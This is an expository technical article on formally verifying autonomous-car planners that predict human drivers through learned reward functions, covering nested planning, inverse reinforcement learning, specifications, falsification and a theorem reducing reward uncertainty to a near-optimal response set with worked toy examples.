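# Formal verification of robot planners against errors in learned human reward functions

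## The planner, its model of the human, and what verification means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof and systematic search to determine whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers routinely apply it to computer chips and software. A robot that moves among people is harder to verify because its safety depends partly on what the people do. Some robots predict how a nearby person will respond to each of the robot's possible actions. They model the person as maximising a reward function, a numerical score for courses of events, which engineers have fitted to recorded human behaviour. This learned human reward (R_H) never quite matches the true human reward (R_H†), the unknown function that the person is assumed to actually maximise. Verification must determine whether the robot stays safe when the two differ by a limited amount.

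*Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) illustrates the problem with a lane change. A white autonomous car has to move into the lane of an orange car with a human driver. The white car's learned model predicts that the driver will look after her own safety and follow a path, trajectory A, that leaves room for the merge, so the white car starts to move over. But she follows a slightly different path, trajectory B, and the merge is no longer safe. This can happen even if she isn't reckless, as long as her priorities differ slightly from those in the model. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia found such collisions in simulation.

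A car that waited for her to pass would have avoided the danger, and autonomous cars tended to wait. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the simple models of other drivers that these cars relied on. In these models, the other car keeps its velocity, follows one of a few known trajectories, or strays within fixed bounds. All of them leave out the effect of the robot's own movements on the other driver. As a result, the robot only tries to stay out of the way. It will not edge into a lane to see whether someone yields, or creep into an intersection to claim its turn.

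The alternative goes back to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their car merges in front of a human driver because it predicts that she will slow down, or backs up slightly at an intersection so that she goes first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them by hand. In a longer version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that a car planning this way is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle, though they grant that the older approach was "physically safe". But a merge that relies on the other driver braking is safe only if she brakes roughly as predicted.

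### The nested planning problem

An interaction-aware planner is a planner that chooses the robot's actions by predicting how the human will respond to them. To set out the calculation, Sadigh and colleagues treat the two cars as a single system. Its state x holds the position, heading and speed of both. At each time step the robot applies an action u_R and the human an action u_H, each made up of steering and acceleration, and a function f, the dynamics, gives the next state:

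x′ = f(x, u_R, u_H)

In the 2019 experiments, f is a point-mass model. Speed and heading determine how each car's position changes, steering turns the heading at a rate proportional to speed, and friction reduces the speed by a fraction. There is one human and one robot, the robot observes the whole physical state, and f contains no randomness. The starting state x⁰ and the two action sequences therefore determine the entire trajectory.

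The planner looks ahead a set number of steps, N, called the horizon. From here on u_R and u_H stand for whole sequences of N actions. The robot's reward over the horizon, R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H), adds up its rewards at the separate steps, for instance for getting into the new lane and keeping clear of other cars. R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H) is the corresponding sum for the human. The calculation has one optimisation inside another:

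1. Take a candidate plan u_R for the robot.
2. Predict the human's best response û_H(x⁰, u_R), the sequence that maximises R_H while u_R stays fixed.
3. Score the candidate by the robot's reward given that response, R_R(x⁰, u_R, û_H(x⁰, u_R)).
4. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

The robot carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, observes the new state and solves the problem again over the next N steps. Engineers call this model predictive control. Sadigh uses it because computing a policy for every situation is intractable in a system like this one, and because the robot's sensors have a limited range.

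A toy case with invented numbers shows the logic. The robot can merge or wait, and the human can brake or hold her speed.

| Robot's plan | Human's response | R_H | R_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Brake | 1.0 | 5 |
| Merge | Hold speed | 0.9 | −10 (collision) |
| Wait | Brake | 0.4 | 2 |
| Wait | Hold speed | 1.2 | 2 |

If the robot merges, the model predicts that the human will brake, because the human's reward is 1.0 for braking and 0.9 for not braking. Merging therefore scores 5 and waiting scores 2, so the robot merges. The comparison leaves out the collision, although an error of just over 0.1 in one of the human's rewards would have made the model predict it.

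Real steering and acceleration are continuous, so the planner cannot run through a list. It improves a candidate plan by following the gradient of R_R, and for that it has to know how the human's best response shifts when the robot's plan shifts. Sadigh obtains this from a simple fact: at the human's best response, the derivative of R_H with respect to her own actions is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to u_R gives

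∂û_H/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The matrix in brackets measures how sharply her reward peaks at her best response. Other things equal, the sharper the peak, the less her best response changes when the robot changes its plan. L-BFGS, a standard gradient method, uses this expression to find a plan in close to real time. The plan is a local optimum, better than similar plans but not necessarily the best overall.

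Step 2 also assumes that the human responds to the robot's plan as though she could foresee it over the whole horizon, and that she never tries to influence it in turn. This makes the interaction a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game. Sadigh chose this over a full two-player game because the full game is computationally prohibitive and because people do not work out equilibria in everyday tasks. Sadigh justifies the assumed foresight by arguing that the horizon is short enough for a driver to extrapolate what the robot is doing, but concedes that the model would not work well in adversarial situations.

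The 2019 method for finding failures does not depend on any of this machinery. Sadigh and colleagues point out that it needs only the robot's action sequence, which could also come from a neural network or a sampling-based planner.

### Where the human reward comes from

The learned human reward is a weighted sum of features, which are quantities that the designers expect a driver to care about. At each step r_H = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H), where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. Sadigh and colleagues use five:

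- distance to the boundaries of the road
- distance to the middle of the lane
- heading, that is, how the car points relative to the road
- velocity, which in the thesis enters as the squared difference from the speed limit
- distance to other vehicles, for avoiding collisions

The distance features are bell-shaped curves. The thesis makes the road-boundary term proportional to exp(−c·d²), where d is the distance to the boundary and c is a scaling factor, so the term has the most effect near the edge and fades quickly away from it. The collision feature is a bell around the other car, stretched along the direction of travel.

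The designers choose the features, and the weights come from data. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general name for methods that start from observed behaviour and work back to a reward function that would explain it. Real drivers are not perfectly consistent, so the method has to allow for actions that are less than optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a probabilistic version for driving data that are "inherently noisy and imperfect", and the later planners build on it. The probability of an action sequence rises exponentially with its reward:

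P(u_H | x⁰, w) = exp(R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H)) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every sequence the human could have chosen, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Fitting picks the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. A person whose choices follow this formula is called noisily rational. Many versions multiply the reward by a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she chooses the best action more consistently. The formula above has β = 1, so scaling up all the weights has the same effect as raising β.

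Computing Z is the hard part, since it ranges over all possible sequences. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, whose technique Sadigh used, avoid it by approximating the reward near each demonstration with a quadratic function. Z then has a closed form, and the log-likelihood of a demonstration becomes

½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

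where g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, H the matrix of its second derivatives and d the number of action variables. The favoured weights are those that put the demonstration near the top of a steep peak. An advantage of this is that the demonstrations need only be locally optimal. Levine and Koltun's example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is not the best one. The drawback, for anyone interested in safety, is that the fit uses the shape of the reward around what the driver did and no direct information about distant alternatives, and a dangerous response may well be one of those. The data in Sadigh's thesis were also narrow: demonstrations from a single driver in a simulator, among autonomous cars on precomputed routes.

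The fit treats the driver as noisily rational, but step 2 of the planner treats her as an exact maximiser who always takes the most probable action. In the toy case, if her only options after a merge are braking, with a reward of 1.0, and holding speed, with a reward of 0.9, their probabilities are about 52% and 48%. The planner treats braking as certain. If it averaged over both responses, it would score merging at about −2.1 and wait.

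Sadigh tested the planner on ten people using a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. When the robot planned to slow them down by merging in front, they drove significantly slower than in the control condition, and in two further scenarios they also moved as the robot had planned. Their trajectories did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly, and Sadigh says that real users do not act exactly as the model predicts. This is good evidence that the model correctly predicts the direction of people's responses on average, but it does not guarantee that the planner will avoid collisions, because a single departure from the prediction can cause one.

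### Specification, verification, falsification, certificate

A specification states precisely what must always hold or never happen. For the lane change, it could be that the distance between the cars stays above some minimum at every step of the horizon. Engineers often write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for saying that something holds always, eventually or until something else occurs. Signal temporal logic, one of the languages in Sadigh's thesis, gives a number as well as true or false. For the minimum-distance requirement, the number is the smallest margin at any step, so 0.5 means that the cars always had at least half a unit to spare, and −0.5 means that at some moment they were half a unit too close. The requirement applies to the whole system and does not mention R_H. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends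 this approach because a correct learned component is hard to specify, while a requirement that a car keep its distance is fairly easy to write down.

Verification ordinarily takes a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a specification Φ, and checks whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the answer is no, it usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which Φ fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that E makes explicit the assumptions under which the system is to be verified. These assumptions are simpler for ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof against a formal specification, and notes that the correctness of such software is defined relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas robot designers know the environment only in part. For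 the merging car, S is the planner together with the car it controls, and E is the other driver. If E allows her every physically possible action, she can always swerve into the robot, so the answer is no but uninformative; Seshia and colleagues warn that models this broad produce too many spurious bug reports. If E contains only the response that maximises R_H, we learn little from a yes, because the planner chose its plan by predicting that same response. A useful E must therefore include more than the predicted response but exclude some physically possible actions.

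Falsification is the search for one allowed behaviour that breaks the specification. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit of that name, gives a typical example in which a simulated car must steer around a disabled vehicle and some traffic cones while keeping a minimum distance from the cones. The toolkit varies the scene, and the margin by which each run met the requirement guides the search towards scenes in which the controller fails. One failure proves that the controller violates the specification, but finding none doesn't prove that it complies, because the search may have missed a failure. The term "verification" is sometimes used loosely to include such searches. Seshia and colleagues count heuristic searches like this one as formal verification, while noting that some people call them "semi-formal". The 2019 paper on the lane change also has "Verifying" in its title, although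 its algorithm is a falsifier.

A certificate is a proof or a statistical bound showing that the specification holds under stated assumptions. A proof covers every behaviour that E allows, including those never simulated. A statistical bound is weaker. It might show that the probability of a collision is at most 1%, assuming that the drivers the robot meets resemble those in the data. Even if the mathematics is correct, either kind can fail on the road if the driver in the next lane does something that E left out.

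## Stating the claim: which humans the robot must be safe with

Before engineers can verify the lane change, they have to decide which drivers the environment model E contains. This step is rarely hard in hardware and software verification. Seshia and colleagues name two of the traditional successes, device drivers and cache coherence protocols (the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same data in agreement). In both, the system meets its environment at a well-defined interface, so the engineer can let the environment do anything the interface permits, including some things that will never happen. *Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to coordinate. A proof that the parts never all end up waiting for each other holds for every user, whoever they are and whatever they want from the program.

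### How the task differs from ordinary verification

With the merging car, the engineer is unsure what the other driver will do only because the driver's objective is uncertain. A model of a device driver's environment describes possible inputs, such as requests from programs, whereas the merging car's environment is a set of possible reward functions. The engineer has to solve an optimisation problem for each function to find out what the other driver would do. In the toy case, the learned reward after a merge is 1.0 for braking and 0.9 for holding speed, and the engineer is unsure whether those two numbers are right.

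A small error in the learned rewards can change the driver's behaviour completely. Suppose her true rewards are 0.94 for braking and 0.96 for holding speed. Each is only 0.06 away from the learned value, but her best response switches from braking to holding speed, and the cars collide. In many other control problems, a slightly larger disturbance has a slightly larger effect, at least over a short time. For example, a gust that is a little stronger than expected pushes a drone a little further off course.

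How much an error matters also depends on what the robot does. If the robot waits, the learned rewards are 1.2 for holding speed and 0.4 for braking, and errors of 0.06 can't reverse the order. The same uncertainty about the driver therefore leaves one possible response to waiting and two to merging. Evidence about how people behave around one planner is thus weak evidence about how they will behave around another, which limits what simulation can show. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives an example in which engineers have shown that a simulator reproduces the accident rate of one driving policy almost exactly. They then change the policy, and once in a hundred million times the new one makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may well not model how people react to that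 movement, because the old policy never made it.

The size of the uncertainty, δ, also comes from data. An engineer can often take the limits of a software environment from the interface design, but a human driver has no design to consult, so δ has to be estimated by studying people. Sadigh and colleagues used 100 questions about which of two trajectories a person preferred. Different people or trajectories might have given a larger δ, and a plan that passed with the smaller value could fail with the larger one. Seshia and colleagues argue that a learned environment model must explicitly represent the uncertainty in its parameters so that both the verifier and the controller can account for it.

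The problem is awkward because the planner chooses its plan using the same model that is in doubt, whereas a cache coherence protocol doesn't choose its messages by predicting what the processors will request next. The robot merges because R_H predicts that the driver will brake. If the model had erred in the other direction, ranking holding speed above braking, the robot would have waited and lost a little time. Overestimating how accommodating the driver is therefore tends to produce a risky plan, while underestimating it tends to produce an overly cautious one. Good average accuracy on recorded driving offers limited reassurance, because the planner favors situations in which the model predicts that people will give way.

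### The claim and its quantifiers

Let u_R* be the plan that the robot computed using R_H, let ξ(x⁰, u_R*, u_H) be the trajectory that results when the human responds with u_H, and let F be the failure set, that is, all trajectories that break the specification. The claim to verify is:

For every reward function R_H† with |R_H†(ξ) − R_H(ξ)| < δ on all trajectories ξ,
and for every u_H that maximises R_H†(x⁰, u_R*, u_H),
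ξ(x⁰, u_R*, u_H) ∉ F.

The bound comes from Sadigh and colleagues and applies to every combination of starting state, robot plan and human actions. This is a strong condition, because the claim excludes any driver whose true reward differs from the learned reward R_H by more than δ on even one trajectory, including one she would never choose. Within that bound, the true reward can have any form. Sadigh and colleagues point out that it may not be a weighted sum of features, or may depend on something the designers forgot. It may also differ from R_H because engineers fitted R_H to a group of drivers and the robot has met one particular driver.

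The words "every u_H" matter when the driver has more than one best response. If her true reward is 0.95 for both braking and holding speed, she may do either, and a verifier that checked only one could miss the collision.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. The robot must commit to one plan that is safe with every allowed driver. It would be easier to show that a safe plan exists for each driver, such as merging in front of drivers who will brake and waiting for those who won't. But the robot can't tell which kind of driver it has met, so this weaker claim would hold even for a robot that merges and crashes.

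The claim covers a single starting state x⁰. An engineer who wants to approve the lane change in general needs the claim to hold for every gap and every pair of speeds at which the robot might begin it. Sadigh and colleagues report results for only one initial arrangement of the cars in each of two scenarios, which doesn't establish what happens from other starting positions.

The negation of the claim is that some reward function within δ of R_H has an optimal response that leads to failure. Finding such a response is the falsification problem that Sadigh and colleagues set out to solve. They also observe that a large enough deviation can usually produce a failure, so a yes or no answer for a single δ is of limited use. The violation threshold (δ*), the smallest error bound at which some allowed human behaviour makes the robot fail, is more informative. In the toy case, the threshold for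 merging is 0.05, because errors of that size can raise the reward for holding speed to 0.95 and lower the reward for braking to 0.95. Waiting has no threshold, since neither response to it ends in a collision.

### What a value of δ means

Suppose that a driver's true reward equals the learned reward plus 5 on every trajectory. She behaves exactly as the model predicts, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which is best. Yet the two functions differ by 5 everywhere, so a bound of δ = 0.1 would exclude her. Sadigh and colleagues offer a way around this, which is to bound the error in the difference between any two trajectories A and B:

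|[R_H†(A) − R_H†(B)] − [R_H(A) − R_H(B)]| ≤ 2δ

The constant cancels, and they note that their method works just as well with this weaker condition.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant causes more trouble because it changes the violation threshold. If an engineer multiplies every learned reward by 10, the predicted best response and the robot's plan stay the same, but the gap between braking and holding speed grows from 0.1 to 1.0, and the violation threshold for merging rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The claim that the merge tolerates an error of 0.3 is then true on the new scale but false on the old one, although the cars and the driver haven't changed.

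The noisily rational model converts reward errors into changes in probability. With β = 1, the ratio between the probabilities of two action sequences is the exponential of the difference between their rewards, so a sequence whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. Errors of up to δ in both rewards can change that ratio by a factor of at most e^(2δ), which is 1.22 for δ = 0.1. The toy merge looks fragile because its threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a factor of about 1.11, so it can fail if the model overstates the odds of braking against holding speed by only 11%.

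This gives the learned reward a scale, but real drivers also differ in how consistently they pursue the same aims. A driver whose true reward is twice the learned one has the same best responses as the model. The two functions may still differ by far more than δ, so the bound would exclude her even though she behaves as the planner predicts. Excluding her doesn't cause the verification to miss any failures, but δ measures the distance between reward functions, which is only loosely related to how differently two people drive.

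The planning horizon also matters because R_H is a sum over N steps. An error of 0.01 at each step can add up to 0.1 over ten steps and 0.2 over twenty, so a value of δ estimated from short trajectories can't be reused for a planner with a longer horizon.

### Four ways to draw the set of humans

Engineers can decide which people belong in E by bounding the reward of each trajectory, bounding the weights of the features, excluding actions to which the learned model assigns too low a probability, or limiting the actions directly. In the table, Φ is the sum of the features over the horizon.

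| What the engineer limits | What the human may do |
|---|---|
| Reward values | Anything optimal under some reward that stays within δ of R_H on every trajectory |
| Feature weights | Anything optimal under w′ · Φ, where the weights w′ lie within a distance ε of the learned weights w |
| Likelihood | Any action to which the learned model gives at least a probability p_min |
| Actions | Any action within stated limits on speed, acceleration, braking and response time |

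**Reward values.** The formal claim uses this set. Sadigh and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the near-optimal response set, which contains all human action sequences whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best available. The driver's reasons therefore don't matter. For example, a driver looking at her phone doesn't notice the merge and holds her speed, without maximising anything. With δ = 0.06, the toy case still covers her because holding speed scores 0.9, which is within 0.12 of the best response. If the learned reward for holding speed were 0.2, the same bound would exclude her, although she would be just as likely to be looking at her phone. Questions about which trajectory people prefer don't measure how often they look away from the road, so there is no particular reason to expect a δ estimated from such questions to cover inattention.

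The same set includes people whose true reward does not vary smoothly. For example, it might be almost δ above R_H on one collision course and almost δ below it on a course a few centimetres to the side. Real preferences are unlikely to look like this, so some of the failures a verifier finds may be false alarms.

**Feature weights.** A bound on the weights rules out such jumps. Suppose braking after a merge earns the driver 0.5 more than holding speed for keeping clear of the robot and 0.4 less for her velocity, so braking is better by 0.1, as before. A driver who puts 25% less weight on clearance gains only 0.375 from braking and still loses 0.4, so she holds her speed. Since the same weights apply everywhere, she should also follow other cars more closely, and an engineer can check recorded driving for people like her. Bounding the weights also limits how much the reward can change, because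 (w′ − w) · Φ can't exceed ε times the greatest length of the vector Φ.

No choice of weights can express a concern that isn't among the features. A driver with a loose load may avoid braking hard, and none of the five features in the lane-change model would capture that. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a household example. A person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's features don't include distance from the table. Even a robot that tracks its uncertainty will only compare its hypotheses with one another, when it needs to check whether any of them is right. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the weights, so that a low β under every hypothesis warns that something is missing. They acknowledge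 that a rich enough set of hypotheses may still explain the person's behaviour fairly well, in which case the robot will mistake the missing feature for slight noise.

**Likelihood.** Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, discard the human's unlikely actions and treat all the others as equally possible. In their running example, a robot crosses a room where a person is walking, and the robot's model assumes that the person is heading for one of two goals. For each goal, the model gives the walking direction a normal distribution centred on the goal, with a standard deviation of 45°. If the robot knew the goal and kept every direction at least half as probable as the central one, it would allow for directions up to 53° to either side. In one case, the person instead walks straight between the two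 goals. The robot's prediction can still include that path, because it depends much less on the exact probabilities than an ordinary probabilistic forecast does.

This kind of cut-off is closely related to the bound on reward values. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, the near-optimal response set contains the action sequences that are more than e^(−2δ) times as probable as the most probable one. But Bansal and colleagues apply their cut-off at each moment, whereas the reward bound applies to the whole sequence. A person whose choice barely passes the cut-off at every step stays inside their set, even if the whole sequence is extremely improbable.

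The cut-off removes rare actions, and a rare action may be what causes the accident. The form of the model also excludes some actions, whatever the cut-off. In the running example, the person chooses only a direction and walks at a given speed, so no value of p_min will include someone who suddenly stops.

**Actions.** An engineer can also leave out the human's motives. Worst-case reachability computes every state the human could physically reach. It covers the inattentive driver, the one with the loose load and the one who maximises nothing, provided the assumed limits on their movement are right. Bansal and colleagues call the resulting predictions overly conservative and say they make robots much less efficient.

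In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the legal duty of care to narrow the set of humans. They concede that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by others can't stop one of them from driving into it. They therefore ask that the automated car never cause an accident and that it compensate for other drivers' "reasonable" mistakes. This changes the specification as well as the set of humans, because a collision that is entirely someone else's fault no longer counts as a failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the numerical values of "reasonable" to discussion with regulators. Once those values are set, proof becomes feasible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no collisions occur along the direction of travel under RSS.

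The choice of limits greatly affects how much distance an automated car must keep. Suppose an automated car is following another car, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and needs half a second to respond before it brakes at 5 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking above that level as an emergency manoeuvre. The automated car travels 50 metres before it stops. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², the maximum that German rules allow developers to assume, it stops in 20 metres, so the automated car has to keep a gap of at least 30 metres. If the car in front could brake at no more than 5 m/s², 10 metres would be enough.

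IEEE, an engineering association that issues technical standards, has tried to settle which assumptions of this kind developers must make. IEEE (2022) lists its standard, IEEE 2846, as published in April 2022 and active, with an amendment numbered 2846a-2025. According to IEEE (2026), the amendment adds scenarios and road users. Its approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and the formal version was due that summer. The standard concerns "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's overview of January 2022 defines as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A driver need not assume that the car ahead will suddenly brake as hard as is theoretically possible, or that a pedestrian on the pavement will leap sideways into the road.

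For each of seven initial scenarios, the overview lists quantities that the developer has to bound, such as a pedestrian's speed or a leading car's braking. It gives the bounds as symbols, and a separate guide from 2025, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose the values. The choice is not obvious, because measured behaviour varies widely. For people crossing against the rules at intersections, the overview's measurements include an average speed of 1.8 m/s and a maximum, for someone running, of 12.4 m/s. In two seconds, a person would cover less than 4 metres at the average speed and almost 25 metres at the maximum.

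Some of the bounds require other people to act. For a vehicle behind the automated car, the assumptions include a maximum response time and a minimum braking rate. A merge can then pass if the gap is long enough for a driver who reacts in time, whereas worst-case reachability would allow her never to brake. The assumptions again exclude the driver with the phone once she looks away for longer than the response time. IEEE's working group also places prediction and perception errors outside the scope of the standard and says that compliance doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

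Seshia and colleagues suggest that such assumptions should be as weak as possible while still guaranteeing the specification, and that the robot should be able to monitor them while it operates. Limits on actions are easy to monitor, since a car can measure how hard the vehicle in front is braking. A bound on the reward is harder to monitor. The robot can check whether the driver's actions so far are compatible with a near-optimal response, but it may not detect a violation until she has already failed to brake. However, limits on actions don't use what the robot has learned about when people give way, so the bound on reward values is a sensible starting point for a planner that depends on their giving way, provided it isn't taken to cover distraction.

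### Why failure should not mean a low robot reward

The claim also depends on F. Sadigh and colleagues look for the human response that gives the robot the lowest reward R_R, and they treat R_R < 0 as a collision instead of using a separate failure set. R_R combines avoiding collisions with getting into the new lane and obeying the rules of the road, so whether this works depends on how the designers weighted those parts. Designers may also want to penalise harsh braking for passengers' comfort.

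Suppose completing the lane change earns the robot 10 points and a collision loses it 8. If the robot completes the change but clips the other car, it scores 2. If a different response from the driver makes it brake hard and give up the manoeuvre, it loses 3 points for discomfort and scores −3. A search for the lowest reward will return the uncomfortable but harmless response, which the rule R_R < 0 will label a collision, and will not report the real collision. Changing the penalty for discomfort could change the verdict even if the cars moved in exactly the same way.

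Even the reward's collision term is a poor guide to whether a collision has occurred. Its bell shape makes it change smoothly with distance, so a miss by a few centimetres scores nearly the same as contact.

A failure set avoids these problems because it refers only to the physical trajectory. If d(t) is the distance between the bodies of the two cars at step t and d_min is the smallest acceptable distance, the margin is

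m(ξ) = min_t d(t) − d_min

and F contains every trajectory with m(ξ) < 0. This is the margin of signal temporal logic. A search can follow it towards a failure just as it could follow the reward, but its zero has a fixed meaning. Seshia and colleagues recommend quantitative specifications of this kind as a bridge between the yes-or-no requirements of formal methods and the reward functions of machine learning.

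F still has to be written with care. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, concludes that formal criteria give strong guarantees only when they represent the task accurately. The vehicle model in the lane-change experiments treats each car as a point, but two 4.5-metre cars in line with each other touch when their centres are 4.5 metres apart, so d(t) has to allow for their size. F should also include trajectories where the horizon ends before a collision but too late for braking to prevent it, for example with the robot travelling at 20 m/s one metre behind a stationary car.

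## Turning a question about reward functions into a limit on human actions

To refute the claim, a verifier has to find one driver who breaks it. Sadigh and colleagues pose this as an optimisation problem. The starting state x⁰ and the robot's plan u_R* stay fixed throughout, so R_H(u_H) is short here for R_H(x⁰, u_R*, u_H), and likewise for R_R and R_H†. The task is to

minimise R_R(u_H) over all human action sequences u_H
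for which some function R_H† exists such that
(a) |R_H† − R_H| < δ on every trajectory, and
(b) u_H maximises R_H†.

The words "some function" make this condition hard to check directly. To test a single u_H, a program would have to go through the reward functions near R_H, compute the driver's best response under each, and check whether it is u_H. The program can't just vary a short list of parameters, because R_H† need not be a weighted sum of features. Even on a coarse grid, with ten values each for steering and acceleration, a five-step horizon has 10¹⁰ action sequences, and an arbitrary reward function can set the value of each one separately.

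These are bilevel optimisation problems, in which a leader decides first and a follower then optimises its own objective. *The Robust Bilevel Selection Problem* (2024) describes the uncertain version as having three decision makers: the leader chooses, an adversary picks the follower's objective, and the follower optimises it. In the lane change the robot has already chosen, so the verifier plays the adversary. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization*, call a follower like this driver "wait-and-see", because she knows her objective by the time she acts and only the leader is uncertain. They report that uncertainty about the follower's objective can make a bilevel problem much harder. In one family of problems, letting each coefficient vary within its own interval can move the problem into a higher complexity class. There is a shortcut for the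 set of rewards in (a).

### Theorem 1

Let û_H be the response that the learned model predicts, and let R_H* = R_H(û_H) be its learned reward, the highest available. Sadigh and colleagues prove that conditions (a) and (b) together are equivalent to

R_H(u_H) > R_H* − 2δ.

The inequality no longer contains the unknown reward function. R_H* is a constant that a program computes once, so the only unknowns are the driver's actions, two numbers per time step. The action sequences that satisfy the inequality make up the near-optimal response set.

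Suppose the driver has three possible responses to a merge, and only accelerating leads to a collision.

| Response | R_H | Shortfall from the best | Collision | In the set when δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1.00 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Hold speed | 0.85 | 0.15 | No | 0.075 |
| Accelerate | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.15 |

At δ = 0.1 the set contains yielding and holding speed, so the merge is safe with every driver the bound allows. At δ = 0.16 the set also contains accelerating, so the merge is no longer safe with every allowed driver.

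The proof has two directions. Take first a driver whose true reward R_H† lies within δ of R_H, and let u_H be her best response. Then:

1. R_H(u_H) > R_H†(u_H) − δ, by the error bound.
2. R_H†(u_H) ≥ R_H†(û_H), because she does at least as well with u_H as with the predicted response.
3. R_H†(û_H) > R_H* − δ, by the error bound again.

Combining the three inequalities gives R_H(u_H) > R_H* − 2δ. The error is doubled because the model can score her actual choice up to δ too low and the predicted one up to δ too high at the same time.

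For the other direction, take any u_H that satisfies the inequality. We need a reward function under which a driver would choose u_H. Sadigh and colleagues construct one by adding δ to the learned reward of u_H and subtracting δ from the learned reward of every other sequence. Then u_H scores R_H(u_H) + δ, which is more than R_H* − δ. No other sequence scores more than R_H* − δ, since none had a learned reward above R_H*. So u_H is the best response under the new function. In the example with δ = 0.16, accelerating rises to 0.86, while yielding falls to 0.84 and holding speed to 0.69.

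This step contains a small mistake, which also appears in Sadigh's thesis. The constructed function differs from R_H by exactly δ, but condition (a) requires a difference strictly less than δ, so the function is not allowed. A slightly smaller shift repairs the proof. Let g = R_H* − R_H(u_H) be the shortfall. The inequality gives g < 2δ, so there is a number δ′ with g/2 < δ′ < δ. Adding and subtracting δ′ instead of δ gives u_H a score of R_H* − g + δ′ and every other sequence a score of at most R_H* − δ′. The first score is greater because g < 2δ′, so u_H scores highest. In the example, g = 0.30, and δ′ = 0.155 works because accelerating then scores 0.855, yielding scores 0.845, and every error is below 0.16. The theorem is correct as stated. If the bound allowed errors of exactly δ, the original construction would work unchanged and the inequality would become R_H(u_H) ≥ R_H* − 2δ.

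Neither direction of the proof depends on the robot's reward, R_R. The same action sequences satisfy both sets of conditions, so an engineer can replace R_R with the distance margin m(ξ) and search those sequences for a real collision. The proof also makes no assumption about the form of R_H, which could be a neural network or a sum of five features.

The form of R_H does affect how easy the set is to search. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, study the same kind of set and note that it is convex whenever the follower's problem is convex. The driver's problem isn't convex, because its distance features are bell-shaped. The driver may get a high reward by dropping back or pulling ahead, but a low reward by doing anything in between. The near-optimal set then splits into separate pieces, and a search that starts in one may never reach the other.

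### The violation threshold is half a gap

A formula for the violation threshold follows directly from the theorem, although Sadigh and colleagues do not state it. The robot can fail at a given δ exactly when some response that leads to failure belongs to the near-optimal set. Whether any does depends only on the failing response with the highest learned reward, since that one enters the set first. Call its reward R_H^F. It enters once R_H^F > R_H* − 2δ, so

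δ* = ½ (R_H* − R_H^F).

In the three-action example this gives ½ (1.00 − 0.70) = 0.15.

To compute δ*, a program maximises R_H over the responses that end in the failure set F and subtracts the result from R_H*, which it already has. Sadigh and colleagues instead solved their problem for a range of values of δ and looked for the value at which the robot's reward fell below zero. This threshold was 0.11 for the lane change and 0.025 for a second scenario, in which the robot crosses an intersection. By the formula, the driver's best colliding response was only 0.22 worse for her than the predicted one in the lane change, and 0.05 worse at the intersection. Trying a range of values locates the threshold only to within the step size. In the example, steps of 0.1 would show no failure at 0.1 and a failure at 0.2.

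The program has to compute both maxima in the formula correctly. If it underestimates R_H*, the threshold is too low, which is merely cautious, but if it misses the best failing response, the threshold is too high.

*A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) defines a similar quantity, the stability radius of a solution, as the furthest an uncertain parameter can move from its assumed value while the solution stays optimal or nearly optimal. In the example, yielding has a stability radius of 0.075, because a larger error can make holding speed the better choice. The violation threshold is twice as large because a wrong prediction does no harm unless the driver's actual response is dangerous.

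Besançon and colleagues define a radius of near-optimal feasibility as the largest shortfall in the follower's objective at which the leader still has some acceptable decision. This radius describes the whole situation, whereas δ* describes one plan. In the earlier toy case, the situation has no finite radius because the robot can always wait, but the merge fails at δ = 0.05.

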